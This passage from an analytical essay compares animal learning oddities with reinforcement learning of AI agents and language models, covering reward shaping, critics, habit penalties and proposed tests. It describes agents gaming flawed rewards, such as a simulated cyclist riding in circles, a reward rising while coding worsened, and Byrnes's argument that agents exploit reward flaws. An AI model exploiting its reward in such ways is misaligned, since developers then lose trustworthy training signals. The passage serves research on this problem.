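Bahrpeyma also describes Eric Wiewiora's 2003 proof that, for a simple Q-learning agent that keeps its values in a table, shaping has the same effect on learning as using Φ as the initial values. An inborn liking for coins that took this form would only set the raccoon's initial values, which experience would then correct. The raccoon's rubbing got worse with experience, so a mistaken initial value is a poor explanation for it.

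### Where the protection ends

The simplest way to lose the theorem's protection is to pay for the cue itself. Suppose the raccoon gets a bonus of 0.25 whenever it picks up the coin, with no charge for dropping it. Starting with the coin in its paws, it can drop it and pick it up forever, for a total of:

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.9³ × 0.25 + … = 0.225 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.18

Depositing the coin brings a reward of only 1, so the raccoon now does best by never depositing it. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted reward each time the raccoon dropped the coin.

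In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the rider for getting closer to a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses the bicycle to introduce the theorem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that when a language model writes the reward rules, a bonus for every step can encourage an agent to delay finishing. Even a one-time bonus can change which path is best.

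The theorem also assumes that the real reward is still present during training, so Bahrpeyma excludes cases in which a learned reward model replaces it. The excluded cases include the goblins and a training run reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) in which the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

Wrong values can mislead an actor that doesn't take the whole path into account. Suppose the critic mistakenly gives rubbing the coin a value of 1.5. Starting to rub produces an error of 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = +0.35, and going back to holding the coin produces 0.9 × 1 − 1.5 = −0.60. Together the two steps are worth 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.60 = −0.19, so an actor that learns from the full sum learns to avoid the detour. An actor that learns from each step's error separately learns to start rubbing. But each return to holding also lowers the inflated value, so the agent's habit should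 fade as it keeps learning, whereas the raccoon's did not.

A critic that changes during training also weakens the guarantee, so *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma reports that the proof can cover a changing potential if each step subtracts exactly the value that the previous step added. An actor-critic normally recalculates both values with its latest estimates, so the terms don't quite cancel, and the remainder depends on how fast the critic is changing. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains a language model to write mathematical proofs, uses the theorem only as a guide to what makes a good training signal, since nobody knows the true value of a half-finished proof.

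Finally, the raccoon loses by delaying only because γ is less than 1. If γ were 1, the coin on the floor would also be worth 1, and all four errors in the table would be zero. Training would then neither encourage nor discourage the rubbing, as long as the raccoon eventually deposited the coin. GRPO also doesn't discount within an answer, so useless passages of reasoning can survive training, although that doesn't explain why a useless act would grow.

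### What could tie predicted reward to an action

An AI system can fail as the pigeon does only if expecting a reward triggers a particular act, regardless of what the act achieves. Some engineers have built such a link deliberately. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes "Pavlovian control," in which an agent makes a fixed response when its prediction of an event passes a threshold. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines fast responses to cues with learned choices. If the fixed response canceled the reward, such an agent should behave much like the pigeon, unless its designers let experience weaken the response.

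Most systems have no such component, but three common features look a little like one.

In best-of-n, the system outputs the answer with the highest predicted score, so the prediction controls behavior directly. But a high score doesn't trigger any particular act, and if every score were correct, the system would pick the best answer. It fails when a score is wrong, such as when an answer scores well only because it contains a goblin.

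A program that searches ahead and judges the positions it reaches with a value function can behave like Köhler's dogs, which ran straight at food behind a fence. If the value function measures only the distance to the food, a short search will favor steps toward the fence and may never examine the long way around. More accurate values or a longer search would solve the program's problem, but the dogs failed even though they already knew how to go around.

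Habits from pretraining are the best candidate, because developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022) uses a related penalty to model habits in people and animals. Its agent has two neural networks. One chooses actions, and a simpler one learns to imitate those choices. Training rewards success but penalizes the first network for departing from the second.

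The effect of such a penalty is easiest to calculate for a single choice and a habit that doesn't change. If the penalty is c times the KL distance from the habit, the best compromise is to choose each action with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/c)

where π₀(a) is the habit's probability of action a, and r(a) is the reward for it. Suppose a model has a habit that it follows 99 percent of the time and that now earns nothing, while an alternative that it chooses 1 percent of the time earns 1. If c is 0.1, training moves it to the alternative in 99.6 percent of cases. If c is 0.25, it chooses the alternative in only 36 percent, although the rewards leave no doubt about which action is better.

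A trained system can keep doing something that reduces its reward without making any wrong prediction, much like the raccoon whose inborn bias favored rubbing. But the pull comes from the habit rather than the expectation of reward, so it doesn't get stronger as reward becomes more predictable, as the pigeon's does. If the habit is fixed, the pull also doesn't grow with practice, so it can't produce drift. In Moskovitz's agent the habit does grow with practice, but toward the act that earned the reward, whereas the Brelands' pigs drifted away from that act. Developers can also reduce the penalty to zero, which isn't possible with an animal.

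A language model would match the pigeon more closely if it had an internal signal that it is doing well and a habit that the signal triggers. Models may have such a signal. *The Value Axis* (2026) looked for one in 300 invented conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a metaphor, and the user answers only +1 or −1. It found that models encode whether they are on the right track. Researchers could raise this signal artificially and see whether some habit becomes more common even when it makes the answer worse.

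### Instinct and pretraining

Pretraining resembles instinct in that both come before the first reward, differ between kinds of learner, and limit which behaviors reward can strengthen. Random rewards increased the use of code in one family of models, much as food delivered on a timer brings out pecking in pigeons and scratching in chickens.

The likeness is weaker in what reward can undo. A pigeon's short pecks seem to depend on a system that reward hardly affects. A language model's habits are stored in the same weights that reward training adjusts, so sustained reward should be able to replace them. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning during reward training. When the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, the model's language consistency stayed stable throughout training, but its coding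 results were slightly worse. The Brelands' pigs, by contrast, stopped producing the behavior they had been trained to perform, even though the Brelands rewarded it throughout.

That is only one experiment, and pretraining may not have given the model a strong tendency to mix languages. A stronger tendency might be harder to suppress. Still, anyone claiming that language models show instinctive drift would have to account for this kind of counterevidence.

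Another difference is that evolution favored a link between expecting food and approaching it, while pretraining selects for predicting text. Pretraining gives a model many habits, but there is no obvious reason why expecting reward would trigger any particular one.

An instinct that training can't erase also has advantages. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that an agent whose desires keep adjusting to its reward will eventually exploit every flaw in that reward. He suggests that human compassion escapes this because the brain updates part of it only when other people are present, so a person doesn't unlearn it by getting away with unkindness in private. Protecting some of an AI's motives from further training might help in the same way, so developers might one day want those motives to persist as the pigeon's harmless pecking does. But Byrnes warns that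 the protected motives could be wrong from the start or could apply badly to new situations.

### Hunger and fixed weights

Animals' needs change from hour to hour. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that Pavlovian responses adjust quickly when an outcome changes in value, so they are not simply stored habits. The rats that suddenly approached the salt lever are a striking example. A standard critic can't adjust this way, because its stored values change only in response to new rewards.

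Some learning systems fall in between. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews agents that separately store how much they expect to encounter each outcome and how much that outcome is worth. Suppose a lever leads to sugar water one step later, with a discounted expectation of 0.9. If sugar water is worth 1, the lever is worth 0.9. If illness then changes the worth of sugar water to −1, the lever's value becomes −0.9 without another press. An ordinary critic would still value the lever at 0.9. But if the lever starts to deliver something else, both kinds of agent need new experience to update its value.

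So the rat adapted to a change in its body more flexibly than a standard critic would, but the pigeon was less flexible than a standard actor once pecking made it lose food. Both differences come from inborn responses to specific outcomes, which a standard actor-critic doesn't have. They don't mean that animals are better or worse learners in general.

A language model has no hunger, and its weights usually stay fixed after training. But its instructions can change what counts as success from one conversation to the next, which is closer to a change in an animal's needs than anything the CoinRun agent encounters. A model that responds sensibly to such a change must have learned more than a stored value for each action.

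### Does the distinction matter to the rat?

All of this relies on the difference between Pavlovian and instrumental behavior, and Byrnes doubts that the difference means much to the animal. It matters to experimenters, who decide whether food will depend on what the animal does, but the animal doesn't know which kind of experiment it is in.

Byrnes discusses two experiments from 1960 that the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh cited as evidence that running to food may not be instrumental. In one, by Gonzalez and Diamond, rats walked down an alley to an empty box. The experimenters then put them directly into the box when it was full of food. The next time the rats were in the alley, they ran to the box, although running there had never got them food. In the other, by Logan, rats got food only if they took at least a certain time to run the alley. They ran too fast to get it on about half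 the trials or more.

Mackintosh argued that a mere association between the box and food could explain the running. Byrnes finds it odd to deny that a rat running to get food is acting for the consequences. He thinks the rat pictures food at the end of the alley, likes the idea and runs there. This is a natural reading of the first experiment, since the rats had seen the food in the box. It fits the second less well, because a rat that foresaw the result of hurrying would have slowed down. Perhaps the rats could not judge the time, or perhaps expecting food made them run whether or not running helped.

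Byrnes's theory still separates two kinds of prediction, one general and the other tied to specific bodily events, and he says they match instrumental and Pavlovian learning only roughly. His doubt is therefore mainly about the labels, which is a good reason not to argue over whether an AI system's habit is "really" Pavlovian. Researchers can instead examine the system's parts directly to find out which predictions influence which actions, and whether a bad result can weaken that influence.

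### Four laboratory tests for trained systems

The four animal experiments can also serve as tests, because each one distinguishes between explanations for the same observed behavior. Researchers have already run versions of all four on machines, though mostly for other reasons.

The most direct test for a link like the pigeon's is an **omission schedule**, in which performing the habit forfeits the reward. Shao and colleagues came close to this with their reward rule against Python code. The rule suppressed code and improved performance in models that wrote code often but badly, such as Qwen2.5-7B. On this evidence, the habit was much easier to suppress than the pigeon's pecking.

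A stricter version would compare the habit with a neutral phrase that the model uses equally often, and cancel the reward whenever either appears. The developers would have to leave out any penalty for departing from the earlier model, since that penalty alone could preserve the habit. They should also vary how much reward the model loses by keeping the habit. An ordinary learner should drop a habit sooner when it loses more reward by keeping it, but with a strong Pavlovian link, a larger expected reward would make the habit harder to drop. No one seems to have tried this with a language model.

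One test is to separate the cue from the goal, as moving the coin in CoinRun did for game agents. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) did something similar with language models, but used examples in the prompt instead of reward training. The examples showed a user whose choices always combined a value, such as avoiding harm, with a superficial preference, such as formal wording. The test then made the model choose between the two. Models followed the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Explicitly telling them to follow it raised this only to 33 percent, and letting them reason first lowered it to 25 percent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. So language models can also prefer a superficial cue, as small game-playing networks do, and greater ability doesn't automatically remove that preference.

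Psychologists test whether a rat acts for an outcome or from habit by changing how much the outcome is worth to it. They feed the rat until it is full, then see whether it still presses the lever for food. It should stop if it was acting for the food and continue if it was acting from habit. The experiments on o3 were a form of this test, and the late version of the model responded like an agent pursuing an outcome.

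In a related test, Moskovitz and colleagues trained an agent to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and one place came up more often. The complete agent followed the cue to the rarer place. When they removed the network that made the choices, leaving only the habits, the agent ignored the cue and went to the familiar place. An equivalent test for a language model would be to reward it for a certain style, tell it that users now dislike that style, and measure how much its style changes before giving any further reward.

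The random-reward experiments gave reward regardless of behavior and tested habits from pretraining. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a habit that reward had created. Their agent first earned reward by pressing a lever, and then the reward came whether it pressed or not. The longer it had trained, the longer it kept pressing, as animals do. Removing the habit network weakened this effect. They designed the agent to reproduce such findings, so the result shows that a penalty for departing from habit is enough to cause this persistence. It doesn't show that ordinary AI systems have the same problem.

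The main random-reward experiments with language models had no critic, so repeating them with PPO, which trains one, would test something new. If answers earned a reward of 1 half the time, whatever they contained, an accurate critic would soon predict 0.5 for every prompt. In a standard system, this prediction shouldn't favor any habit. If a habit still grew as the critic learned, but not in a matched run without a critic, the cause would have to involve predicted reward. The habit would then be much closer to the pigeon's peck.
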